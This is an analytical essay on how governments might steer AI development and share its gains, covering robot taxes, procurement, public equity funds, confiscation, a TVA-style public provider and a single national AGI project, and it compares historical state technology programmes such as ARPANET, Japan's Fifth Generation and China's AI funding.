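A government could let companies build whatever is most productive and then share the proceeds. Suppose one path for AI would give a country an output of 100, with 30 going to workers and 70 to the owners of capital. A path friendlier to workers would give 96, with 40 for workers and 56 for owners. If the government could move money at no cost, it should choose the path worth 100 and transfer 10 from owners to workers. Workers would still have 40, and owners would have 60 instead of 56.

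Transfers have costs, though, because taxes discourage some activity and administration takes money. If it costs owners more than 14 to give workers an extra 10, the friendlier path is better. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering does more good where the social safety net is less efficient. It also makes their disagreement with Smith smaller than it looks. Smith relies on cash benefits and taxes on profits, so he needs steering less as long as American governments can deliver them. Korinek and Stiglitz doubted in 2021 that very large transfers could survive politically, and added that jobs give people identity and pride as well as income.

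Korinek and Stiglitz argue that steering at first becomes more useful as technology reduces the value of labour, but that its benefits decline beyond a critical threshold, where they would shift policy towards redistribution. Steering helps people by raising what they can earn from work, and once machines can do nearly everything cheaply, even technology designed to help workers adds little to wages. Any steering that continues should then aim more at human well-being than at making workers productive.

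The May 2025 version of the paper uses a tax on robots to show how the change happens, in a model where one robot can replace one worker. Suppose a robot costs 15 an hour and the wage would be 20 without robots. Competition pushes the wage down to 15. A tax of 2 per robot-hour raises it to 17, and the government can also give the revenue to workers. A tax of 5 gets rid of the robots and restores the wage to 20, but the country loses the extra output. In the model, the best tax is zero unless society gives enough weight to workers' welfare relative to owners'.

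The robot tax raises as much revenue from each robot-hour as it adds to each worker's hourly wage. Once robots work more hours than people, workers therefore gain more from the revenue than from the higher wage, and the tax mainly redistributes income.

Korinek would start building the institutions for redistribution now, and sees steering as a way to gain time for this. He suggests a "Seed Universal Income", a payment to everyone that would grow automatically with income from sources other than work, and mentions public stakes in AI companies as an alternative. Funding the payment could be difficult, since the taxes governments now rely on may stop being useful one after another as AI transforms the economy (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). In an interview with Fortune (2026), Stiglitz predicted that AI would worsen both political and economic inequality unless governments and institutions push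 it in another direction. If he is right, a government that waited for the threshold might find the owners of AI harder to tax than they are today.

### The tools

Taxes require less of officials than other tools do. Korinek and Stiglitz note that labour is the most heavily taxed factor of production, which makes replacing workers look cheaper than it is. Suppose a worker takes home 40, taxes on the job add another 10, and a lightly taxed machine would do the same work for 45. The firm buys the machine, although the worker would have done the job for 40. Lower taxes on labour would reduce this bias without requiring anyone to sort AI systems into good and bad. Korinek also suggests taxing technologies that purely replace workers, but officials would then have to do that sorting. Cutting taxes on labour would also mean funding redistribution from another source.

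Acemoglu thinks taxes may not be enough, because path dependence keeps scientists in the field that is already ahead. In energy, he says, a carbon tax without support for clean research would make the transition slower and more expensive. Korinek wants public funders of AI research to consider its likely effects on workers, perhaps by requiring applicants to assess them. Federal grants to university AI institutes are tiny compared with what companies spend, so they probably matter most for research that companies have little reason to pay for. The Trump administration is trying to use this tool on AI itself by making interpretability a priority, but the announcement doesn't show that researchers have moved into that field.

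Government procurement could steer AI development by enlarging the market for particular kinds of AI. The best evidence for this effect comes from vaccines. Amy Finkelstein, another economist at MIT, studied American policies that enlarged the market for certain vaccines, such as the decision that Medicare, the public insurer for older people, would cover flu shots in full. Clinical trials of these vaccines became 2.5 times as likely. She found no rise in patents, however, so the extra demand may have brought existing knowledge to market without producing much new science. A public health service could try something similar by buying diagnostic AI that advises doctors, one of Korinek's examples of AI that helps workers. Military contracts with AI companies may already be steering research towards military uses in the same way.

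Korinek also proposes giving workers a say in company decisions through works councils and representatives. Workers often know how a tool could help them, but companies have a reason to ignore that knowledge. In Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 model, firms whose workers have bargaining power choose technology that makes those workers easier to replace, even when it is less efficient.

Evidence from Germany suggests that protecting workers without giving them a say over technology could lead to more automation. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that the Hartz reforms, which weakened protection for German workers, were associated with fewer automation patents. They also found that higher wages for low-skilled workers lead to more automation. Giving workers a say might avoid this, but it won't necessarily slow automation, since, as Smith noted, German unions tend to support it.

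All of these tools let officials hand out favours. Acemoglu admits that much past industrial policy became corrupt, and that interest groups have often blocked new technology to protect their privileges. He treats this as an open question and offers no safeguard of his own in the lecture.

### Mazzucato and the public's share

Acemoglu distances himself from Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London who gives the state a larger role. He cites her work as an example of the claim that governments can innovate as well as private companies. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that governments should do more than repair market failures. In her view, public agencies have often created and shaped markets by funding risky early research that private investors avoided, including research behind the internet and the smartphone.

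Acemoglu's official compares projects A and B, which the firm has already thought of. Mazzucato's would also look for a project C, which would lose any firm 5 and bring everyone else 20. Society would gain 15 from C, more than from A or B. A subsidy above 15 would persuade the firm to take it on, but somebody has to think of C first. Mazzucato wants governments to set ambitious goals, which she calls missions, and to use grants, loans and procurement to build a market around them.

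She also wants the public to share the rewards, because it has shared the risk. Suppose a government spends 10 on each of ten projects, nine fail, and a private company makes a profit of 150 from the tenth. A 20% tax on that profit returns 30 of the 100 the public spent, while a half share in the project would return 75. The government could take its share as company stock, royalties, or loans that companies repay only if they succeed. It could also attach conditions to its funding, such as limits on prices or a duty to reinvest profits.

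Mazzucato's principle would entitle the public to a share of the returns whenever a government gave an AI company computing power, data or research money. The usual reply is that the public already benefits through taxes, jobs and the use of the technology. A government that owns shares also has a reason to protect the company from its rivals. Mazzucato's approach is harder for officials than Acemoglu's because they have to judge untried technologies, which he designed his approach to avoid. She answers that venture capitalists also expect most of their investments to fail, and that a government should judge its projects as a group, as they do.

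## The case for public ownership or a state-run AI project

Mazzucato wants the public to own part of what public money helped to build. Others want public ownership of AI whether or not a company took public money, because they think the technology is too dangerous or too valuable to leave to private owners. Politicians and journalists often call all such plans nationalisation, although the plans would put very different people in charge.

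There are four main proposals. A public fund could hold part of each AI company's stock. The state could confiscate the companies. It could leave them private and set up a public AI provider to compete with them. Or it could merge the leading laboratories into a single project, run by one country or by many.

| Proposal | Who votes the shares | Who directs research | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
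| Public fund with 50% of each company | A federal commission and the private owners, half each | Managers, subject to the commission's veto | The public and the private owners, half each |
| Public fund with 5% of each company | Not settled | Managers | Mostly private owners, with a small share for citizens |
| Confiscation | The state, as sole owner | Officials or managers they appoint | The Treasury |
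| Public provider beside private ones | Private owners, in their own companies | A public board, for the provider's own systems | Customers, if prices fall, and the Treasury if there is a surplus |
| One national security project | Private owners, if the companies become contractors | The government, with the companies' researchers | The companies, through contracts and civilian products |
| Joint global laboratory | Depends on the founding agreement | A single management | Member countries, which would receive the models |

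### A public fund

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. He estimates that the resulting fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*. The tax would apply to companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, which could not then share directors with a non-AI company or lend to one, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Google, for example, would have to separate its Gemini models from the search engine that uses them.

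The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would have seven commissioners vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block anything that needs a majority but could not pass anything alone. Managers would therefore keep directing research unless they wanted something the commission opposed. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and these goals can conflict. For example, a model that automated accounting might raise the fund's value but put accountants out of work.

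The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion at first, and Sanders promises payments of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. With about 340 million people, those payments would use up nearly all the money, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that he also wants the fund to support. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year to raise the cash. After ten years, the public's stake in each company, and the votes that come with it, would have shrunk from half to about 30%.

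Sanders argues mainly that AI models learned from the writing, music and conversation of millions of people, so the wealth they generate belongs partly to everyone. "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth," he said in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that Norway and Alaska built their funds on resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Leddy reports. The comparison with those oil funds is loose, because many authors still hold the copyright to their work, and many live outside the United States and would get nothing from an American fund.

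The bill would also tax companies that don't exist yet, once they reach the $200 million threshold. Suppose an investor can put 10 into a new company that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 150. The average return is 15. If the state takes half of any success, the average return falls to 7.5, less than the amount invested, so the investor doesn't invest. A surprise tax on today's companies can't undo past investments, but a permanent rule could discourage newcomers that might compete with those companies.

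Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other executives have proposed a much smaller version, in which a government-backed investment vehicle would hold 5% of each leading American developer, possibly including Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake*. Altman discussed it with Trump, two cabinet secretaries and Sanders. Even if the fund covered every company in Sanders's bill, it would be worth about $700 billion, and a 5% payout would give each American about $100 a year. The payout would do little for someone who had lost a job to AI. The stake would also cost the companies little, and RTTNews' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) describes the offer as partly an effort to improve relations with the administration.

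Neither fund exists. Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though the general idea of sharing AI profits has supporters in both parties, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Like his bill to ban superintelligence, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Altman's plan was at an early stage in July and would probably also need Congress's approval. In October Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", but The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* explains that the fund will be a company that Anthropic owns. The public would be a beneficiary but would have no vote. The plan still needs stockholders' approval, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

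### The government as shareholder

The Trump administration has become a large shareholder without any such fund. The Cato Institute counts stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* gives a separate count of 43 deals worth around $30 billion, including warrants (rights to buy shares later). Most are in minerals, chips and quantum computing. The administration paid $8.9 billion for its Intel stake, whose value rose as high as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. Neither report describes a deal that gives the government a stake in a frontier AI developer.

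The US government could take a stake in Nvidia next. After the company's board reinstated Jensen Huang, Trump said of the idea, "maybe I should do it", according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. He has also said he worries about legal problems such as insider trading. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

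DeHaven compares a government that owns companies to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. The government buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and can prosecute them, so a rival of a company it partly owned could never be sure of fair treatment. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, has warned of a fusion of state and company. If that happened, a favour to the company would look like good management of public property, and criticism of it could look like an attack on the government.

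Ownership also gives a state a reason never to let its companies fail. In November 2025 Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI, saying that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that collapsed. Altman agreed, writing that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (quoted in AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*, 2025). A government that owns none of the five can keep to that policy more easily than one that owns half of each. Sanders's bill would forbid the fund to spend its money on bailouts, and his office says that companies, not the government, would bear any losses. But the fund would hold half the shares, so it would bear half of any fall in their value. Congress could also rescue a company with other money, or a regulator could help it by regulating its products leniently.

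The same interest could weaken safety rules. Suppose officials delayed a dangerous model and the AI companies lost 10% of their value. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the next year's payment would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller cheque but not the accident that the delay prevented. Under Altman's plan the loss per person would be about $10, so officials would be less tempted to relax the rules.

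Supporters of public stakes reply that unelected private owners also have a financial interest in unsafe models. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accept that the administration made its deals with little public debate. But they think the real question is whether the public gets a say in how a few companies change work and public discussion. They note that governments in Europe and Asia commonly own parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault.

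Their case is stronger for a fund that Congress creates, with known rules and published votes, than for the present collection of deals. Such a fund would still have the referee problem, which arises however openly the government acquired its shares. A bipartisan commission wouldn't be safe from a president either, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has widened presidents' power to dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

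Public ownership can separate profit from control. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for nonvoting shares, which would pay citizens without giving officials any say, and for golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Nonvoting shares would suit someone who mainly cares about who profits, but they would still give the state a reason to protect the companies. A golden share pays nothing, so it doesn't create that incentive, but how much power it gave officials would depend on how narrowly the law defined a threat. The U.S. government holds a golden share in U.S. Steel and used it to keep an Illinois plant open.

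### Confiscation

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the state should take AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men, so he sees its control as a question of sovereignty. He quotes an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Outsiders can't tell whether such predictions are sincere or sales talk meant to raise share prices, but Ackerman considers the owners untrustworthy either way.

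Many commenters on Instagram still mistook his argument for a call to bail the companies out, and one pointed out that France paid industry huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. If a half stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, buying them outright at market prices would cost $14 trillion, about twice what the US federal government spends in a year.

The law is a serious obstacle. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, which helps explain why Sanders chose a tax, though critics call his plan unconstitutional too. Ackerman sees the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the legal tool to use. It lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and direct scarce materials, but its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and even that power required payment. In 1952 the Supreme Court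 ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

Danger is also a weaker reason for public ownership than it first appears, because a government can stop a model without owning the company that made it. On 12 June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newest models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell who was foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone until the government was satisfied with its safeguards. The kill-switch bill would write a similar power into law. Regulation can't easily remove the owners' reason to build the next dangerous model, however, and confiscation has an advantage there, provided that the government doesn't want the model for itself. Ackerman worries that the industry is embedding itself in the security agencies, and confiscation would hand it to the government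 those agencies serve.

No bill to confiscate the companies has come close to a vote. Ackerman presents his article as a way to get the American left comfortable with the idea.

### A public provider beside the private ones

The third proposal leaves private companies in place. Its supporters usually cite the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that has sold electricity in the American South since the 1930s, as a precedent. During the First World War, President Wilson began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make explosives. In 1921 the car maker Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs. Local land prices jumped. Congress turned him down, and in 1933 it created the TVA to develop the river under public control. Kim compares Ford with today's technology executives,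 who also promise general prosperity in return for a free hand.

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power to serve as a yardstick for private prices. If private companies charge 10 for electricity that costs 6 to supply, a public provider that charges 7 wins customers, and the others have to cut their prices or explain why they can't. For AI, the price argument is the least persuasive part of the case, since competition is already pushing prices down quickly. A public laboratory might be more useful as a yardstick for safety. If officials ran their own advanced model, they would know what testing and security cost, and could judge a company's claim that it couldn't afford them. They could also build systems that nobody would find profitable. Kim mentions calls for public involvement in models for nuclear fusion, code-breaking and defence, as well as in computing and data.

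The private utilities thought it unfair to use the TVA as a yardstick, because it had federal money behind it. In 1939 the main private electricity company in Tennessee sold out to the TVA, so the public provider replaced its competitor there. Presidents can also influence the TVA. In 2025 Trump dismissed three of its directors, which left the board without a quorum for months.

AI would also be a harder business for a public provider to enter than electricity. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, and a dam works for decades, whereas the leading AI model changes every few weeks. A public provider that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to match private spending every year, and Congress might tire of paying. Slightly older models would cost much less, and they would be good enough for many public services, such as answering questions about benefits.

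This proposal has advanced furthest in small projects, and no government runs a public provider at the frontier. Swiss public universities released a large language model, Apertus, in 2025, though it wasn't close to the best commercial systems. Since 2024, a US National Science Foundation pilot has given researchers access to computing power. Altman suggested in November 2025 that governments build and own AI infrastructure, including a "strategic national reserve of computing power", and keep the profits. He stood to benefit because OpenAI was short of computing power, but many university researchers are short of it too.

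### One project or several

The TVA also supplied power to Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. He thought the companies might agree, more or less voluntarily, to a joint venture with the government, or work for it as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon, rather than be nationalised in the ordinary way. He expected several hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site while private firms went on selling civilian products.

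Aschenbrenner's first reason was that start-ups couldn't protect their models from Chinese intelligence, and he thought only a government could. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copies the file gets the model without paying to develop it. How much this matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so a theft today might save China roughly that long. If AI systems could soon do most AI research themselves, seven months could decide which country stays ahead. His second reason was legitimacy. He would rather have superintelligence under a constitutional chain of command, overseen by Congress and the courts, than under the head of a private company.

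Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined the choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They considered three effects of merging the Western projects:

- **Racing.** A merger would end the race among American companies, so the project could spend some of its lead on safety. But China might see the merger as a threat and speed up.
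- **Security.** Guarding one project is simpler than guarding five, and a government has more resources for it. One project would also be a more valuable target, and China might try harder to rob it.
- **Power.** Several developers can check one another, and customers have somewhere else to go. In a single project a handful of people would control the strongest systems, which could help them to carry out a coup.

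They found it very unclear whether merging would be good or bad overall, but leaned against it because of the third effect. They recommended working to make either arrangement safer rather than pushing for a merger. This seems right on the evidence they had, since the third effect mostly counts against merging, while the first two could count for or against it. But their comparison depends on several projects being able to last.

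Altman has raised the possibility that they won't. In October 2026 he told his staff that the race for superintelligence could end in three ways, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In the ending he called "terrible", one company builds an AI that can improve itself, becomes far richer than its rivals and cuts off their supply of chips or "melts" the chips they have. If that is likely, the realistic alternative to one public project might be one private project, and Aschenbrenner's argument about legitimacy becomes much stronger.

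Altman's other two endings are international. In the "Demis plan", which he named after Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, the main laboratories would merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. It would supply its models to the participating countries, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. With no competing laboratories, nobody would gain by releasing a model too early. But if China stayed out, the race between countries would continue. CERN is also easier to share, because particle physics gives its members little they could use against one another, whereas a frontier model could help one member break into another's computers.

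In the remaining ending, which Altman reportedly prefers, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power, with no public ownership. He told staff that OpenAI would choose within a year which path to promote, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). By 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were asking laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

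OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up a body to regulate themselves, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Infobae expects to start work around the end of 2026. Infobae calls it a reduced version of the merger plan, but it is closer to an inspectorate because it would set standards for companies that remain rivals. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. The September accord in Washington also leaves the companies separate and privately owned. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has a year or two to come true, but so far the government has bought shares in dozens of companies without merging the laboratories or moving their researchers to a secure site.

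## How well governments have steered earlier technologies

People who want the state to build AI often cite the Manhattan Project, and their opponents cite projects that used up public money and produced little. Because both kinds of example are easy to find, it is more useful to compare several programmes on the same points: what the state wanted, which policy tools it used, what it spent, what resulted, and whom historians credit or blame. This comparison works well for the American ARPANET, American atomic energy after 1946, Japan's Fifth Generation computers, the Soviet Union's planned computer network and China's current support for AI, because the governments steered in very different ways.

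### ARPANET and the internet

In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for large computers at universities across the United States. Computers were scarce, and researchers could rarely use one at another university without travelling to it, so ARPA wanted to connect the machines so that people could share them. The officials behind the network gave this as their reason for building it, but CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay from a policy institute in Belgrade, repeats the popular story that it was meant to keep working during a nuclear attack, a problem that Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had studied.

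ARPA's director approved the first $1 million for the network in 1966. The agency hired a small engineering firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman, to build the machines that would pass data between sites, and funded university researchers to work out how the computers would communicate. Some universities didn't want to share their computers, but ARPA was paying for them and could insist. The network went online in 1969 with four sites. Email soon became its main use, although nobody had planned that. In the 1970s researchers with ARPA funding designed TCP/IP, the rules that let separate networks exchange data and so form an internet.

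In 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began running a backbone, the long-distance lines that connect regional networks, and it had spent about $200 million on it by 1995. NSF allowed only traffic connected with research and education, so companies that wanted to sell internet access to businesses had to build their own backbones. Several had done so by the early 1990s. NSF shut its backbone in April 1995 and gave the regional networks money to buy connections from private suppliers. The handover caused some bad feeling because NSF's contractors, including IBM and MCI, had started selling commercial access over lines that the public was helping to pay for. But several suppliers were already competing by the time NSF left, so no company inherited a monopoly.

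Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, credits "well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research environments" for ARPANET's success. The historian Janet Abbate recounts that in the early 1970s ARPA offered the network to AT&T, the most obvious private owner because it ran most of the country's telephones, and AT&T declined. It also helped that early spending was small, so few people outside the agency would have noticed if the network had failed in 1970.

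### American atomic energy

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and left the government with a monopoly, which Congress wrote into law in 1946. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and the plants that made it. The government first wanted weapons, but by the early 1950s it also wanted nuclear power stations, partly for prestige, since Britain and the Soviet Union were building their own. In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel for another ten years.

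To bring companies into nuclear power, the commission paid for research at national laboratories, subsidised early reactors, and supplied fuel on easy terms. In 1957 Congress also limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. The total cost of this support is hard to estimate because the same laboratories and enrichment plants served the weapons programme.

The government had the most influence through a military purchase. The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and the *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. Westinghouse, which had built its reactor, used the same type for the first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Reactors cooled by ordinary water now produce nearly a fifth of American electricity. That is a large share, but it falls far short of the electricity "too cheap to meter"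 that the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, spoke of in 1954. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for decades.

Historians disagree about how much of this decline to blame on regulators and how much on construction costs, high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. They have a clearer case against the commission for both promoting and regulating the industry, a conflict that Congress ended by splitting the commission in 1974. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that water-cooled reactors won because the Navy had given them a head start, and that they may not have been the best choice for power stations. Each new reactor taught engineers more about that type, so buyers had less reason to try another. This is the path dependence in Acemoglu's model, except that here a government purchase gave one technology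 its lead.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had spent decades helping Japanese companies catch up with American ones. In 1982 it began a ten-year project to overtake them by developing a new generation of computers that could reason and hold conversations. A central institute borrowed researchers from eight electronics companies and paid the companies to build the machines. By 1992 the government had spent more than 50 billion yen, about $400 million at that year's exchange rate.

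The institute staked the project on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. For example, given that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, the computer can derive that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Interesting problems need enormous numbers of such steps, so the engineers designed machines in which hundreds of processors carried out steps at the same time.

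The special machines worked, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper in the meantime. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone in the world. Today's AI grew mainly out of neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules.

Most accounts treat the Fifth Generation project as a failure. Defenders reply that it trained many researchers, and that $400 million over ten years is a modest price for basic research. Both judgements can be right, because the ministry promised an industry but ran a research programme. One of its earlier successes came in the late 1970s, when it organised Japanese companies to improve their chip-making together with the clear goal of matching IBM. In the Fifth Generation project, officials and their advisers had to guess what to build, because nobody knew what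 the right machine was.

### The Soviet network that never opened

Soviet scientists and officials tried several times between 1959 and 1989 to build a national computer network. The most ambitious plan was the All-State Automated System, or OGAS, promoted mainly by the Ukrainian computer scientist Viktor Glushkov. It would have connected the country's factories and ministries so that computers could help planners run the whole economy. According to CIRSD, the state would still have made economic decisions through its plans, using computer models to predict where supply and demand would balance. If OGAS had worked, it would have been a direct answer to Hayek's argument about knowledge.

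The Soviet state had stronger formal powers than ARPA did. It owned the computers, the telephone lines and the factories, and the Politburo could order anyone to cooperate. Glushkov's plan would have cost 20 billion rubles and needed some 300,000 operators, according to the New East Digital Archive, and he expected the savings to repay the investment fivefold in 15 years. He asked the Politburo for the money on 1 October 1970 and did not get it. The Communist Party's congress in 1971 backed only local information systems, according to *OGAS*, a P2P Foundation wiki article. Factories and offices got computers, but the state never built the national network to connect them.

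Peters blames rivalry among the institutions that would have had to share the system. Comparing it with ARPANET, he writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the system as a threat to his ministry. Peters told CaMP Anthropology, an academic blog, that economic bureaucracies could resist reform because they were free to pursue their own interest in keeping things as they were. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* puts most of the blame on the defence ministry, whose weapons each had specialised computers that could not work together.

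A reviewer for Furtherfield, an arts organisation, called this thesis "specious", arguing that American researchers were individualists who happened to cooperate. The slogan does stretch the word "capitalists", since ARPA's researchers mostly worked at universities on public money. But the underlying finding is well supported. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) had already traced the proposals through the Soviet bureaucracy, and Peters based his book on that work.

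The failure of OGAS is a weaker test of Hayek's argument than it may seem, because the system never ran. TheArticle notes that reliable data were scarce and could be dangerous to collect, as the 1937 census had shown when it produced unwelcome population figures. A factory manager who hid spare materials from a clerk could also have hidden them from a computer. OGAS might therefore have failed at economic planning even if the ministries had cooperated, though the Soviet Union would still have gained a computer network.

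### China's support for AI

China's government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and economists have measured the effects of two of the tools it uses, state venture capital and government data.

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that by mid-2023 China had 1,863 government venture capital funds with total capital of $912 billion for all industries. These funds put most of their money into other funds, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers of shareholdings and found that about $184 billion reached 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. They counted a company as an AI firm if its official business description contained one of a list of keywords, including "big data" and "automation". About 1.4 million Chinese companies meet this loose definition.

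Before the investment, the firms that private funds chose had produced about three times as much software as those that government funds chose. The government-funded firms then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately funded firms still ended up with more software in total. Percentage growth tends to look larger when a firm starts from less. For example, a firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by only 400% but adds more than twice as many products.

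The government funds may still have helped good firms find private investors. Private funds cluster in rich coastal regions, while government funds also invest in poorer provinces, where a good firm may struggle to meet an investor. In about 71% of the firms that received both kinds of money, the government invested first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm directly than when the government money had come through another fund, so the government's choice of firm seems to have mattered to them.

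Officials may know their local firms well, but investors may also take the state's money as a sign that a firm has political protection. Beraja and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations, and accept that connections and corruption may play a part. The commercial databases they used may also over-represent successful deals. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justified the cost. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study by Stanford researchers, also leaves the question open.

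The evidence on government data is stronger. A company that sells face recognition to a Chinese police force often gets to train its software on the force's street video, which no private company could collect. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether such contracts also help firms make products for ordinary customers, such as shops. Their model can be written as

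commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared know-how, staff and equipment)

F stands for how a firm turns these inputs into software. The firm can use the same data and know-how for police and commercial products, but its engineers can't write both at once. A police contract could therefore raise commercial output by giving the firm better data, or lower it by keeping the engineers busy with police work.

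To find out which effect is larger, the economists studied 919 firms whose first government contract, between 2013 and 2019, was with a public security agency. They called a contract data-rich if the agency's area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median. Three years later, after allowing for industry-wide trends, firms with data-poor contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before the contract, and firms with data-rich contracts had released about 7.7 more. The economists estimate that the extra data accounts for the difference of 1.9 products, or 20.2% of what the firms had produced before the contract. They estimate that it also added 2.9 government software products, or 51.9%.

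The comparison is persuasive because both groups had won police contracts and had followed similar trends beforehand. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, or firms whose contracts came from their home province, where connections might have helped. A weakness is that an algorithm was used to classify which products were commercial, and its median accuracy was 72%. The study also counts products without showing whether the firms made a profit.

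Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that police bought more face recognition after local unrest, and commercial innovation was a by-product. The 2022 study doesn't put a value on lost privacy and civil liberties, and it warns that giving data to chosen firms could discourage others from entering the market. An earlier version, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), also said that a surveillance state's demand could distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses.

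Neither study says much about the language models that now matter most. The contract data stop in 2019 and the investment data in 2023.

### Why a tally would mislead

The share of successes among these cases is a poor guide to how often governments succeed, because the cases are famous ones. Suppose a government backs 20 technologies and three succeed, and fifty years later people remember only those three and the most expensive failure. The government then seems to have been right three times out of four. Critics of government can create the opposite impression by picking mostly failures.

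In 1983, partly in response to Japan, ARPA, the agency that ran ARPANET, began a programme called Strategic Computing. Over ten years it spent an extra $1 billion on computer research aimed at machine intelligence. That was a thousand times its first outlay on ARPANET, before adjusting for inflation. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman found in their history of the programme that it fell well short of machine intelligence. Far fewer people have heard of Strategic Computing than of ARPANET, but private failures are forgotten too. Investors lost billions of dollars when the satellite telephone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999. A fair test would therefore compare officials with real investors, who are also often wrong.

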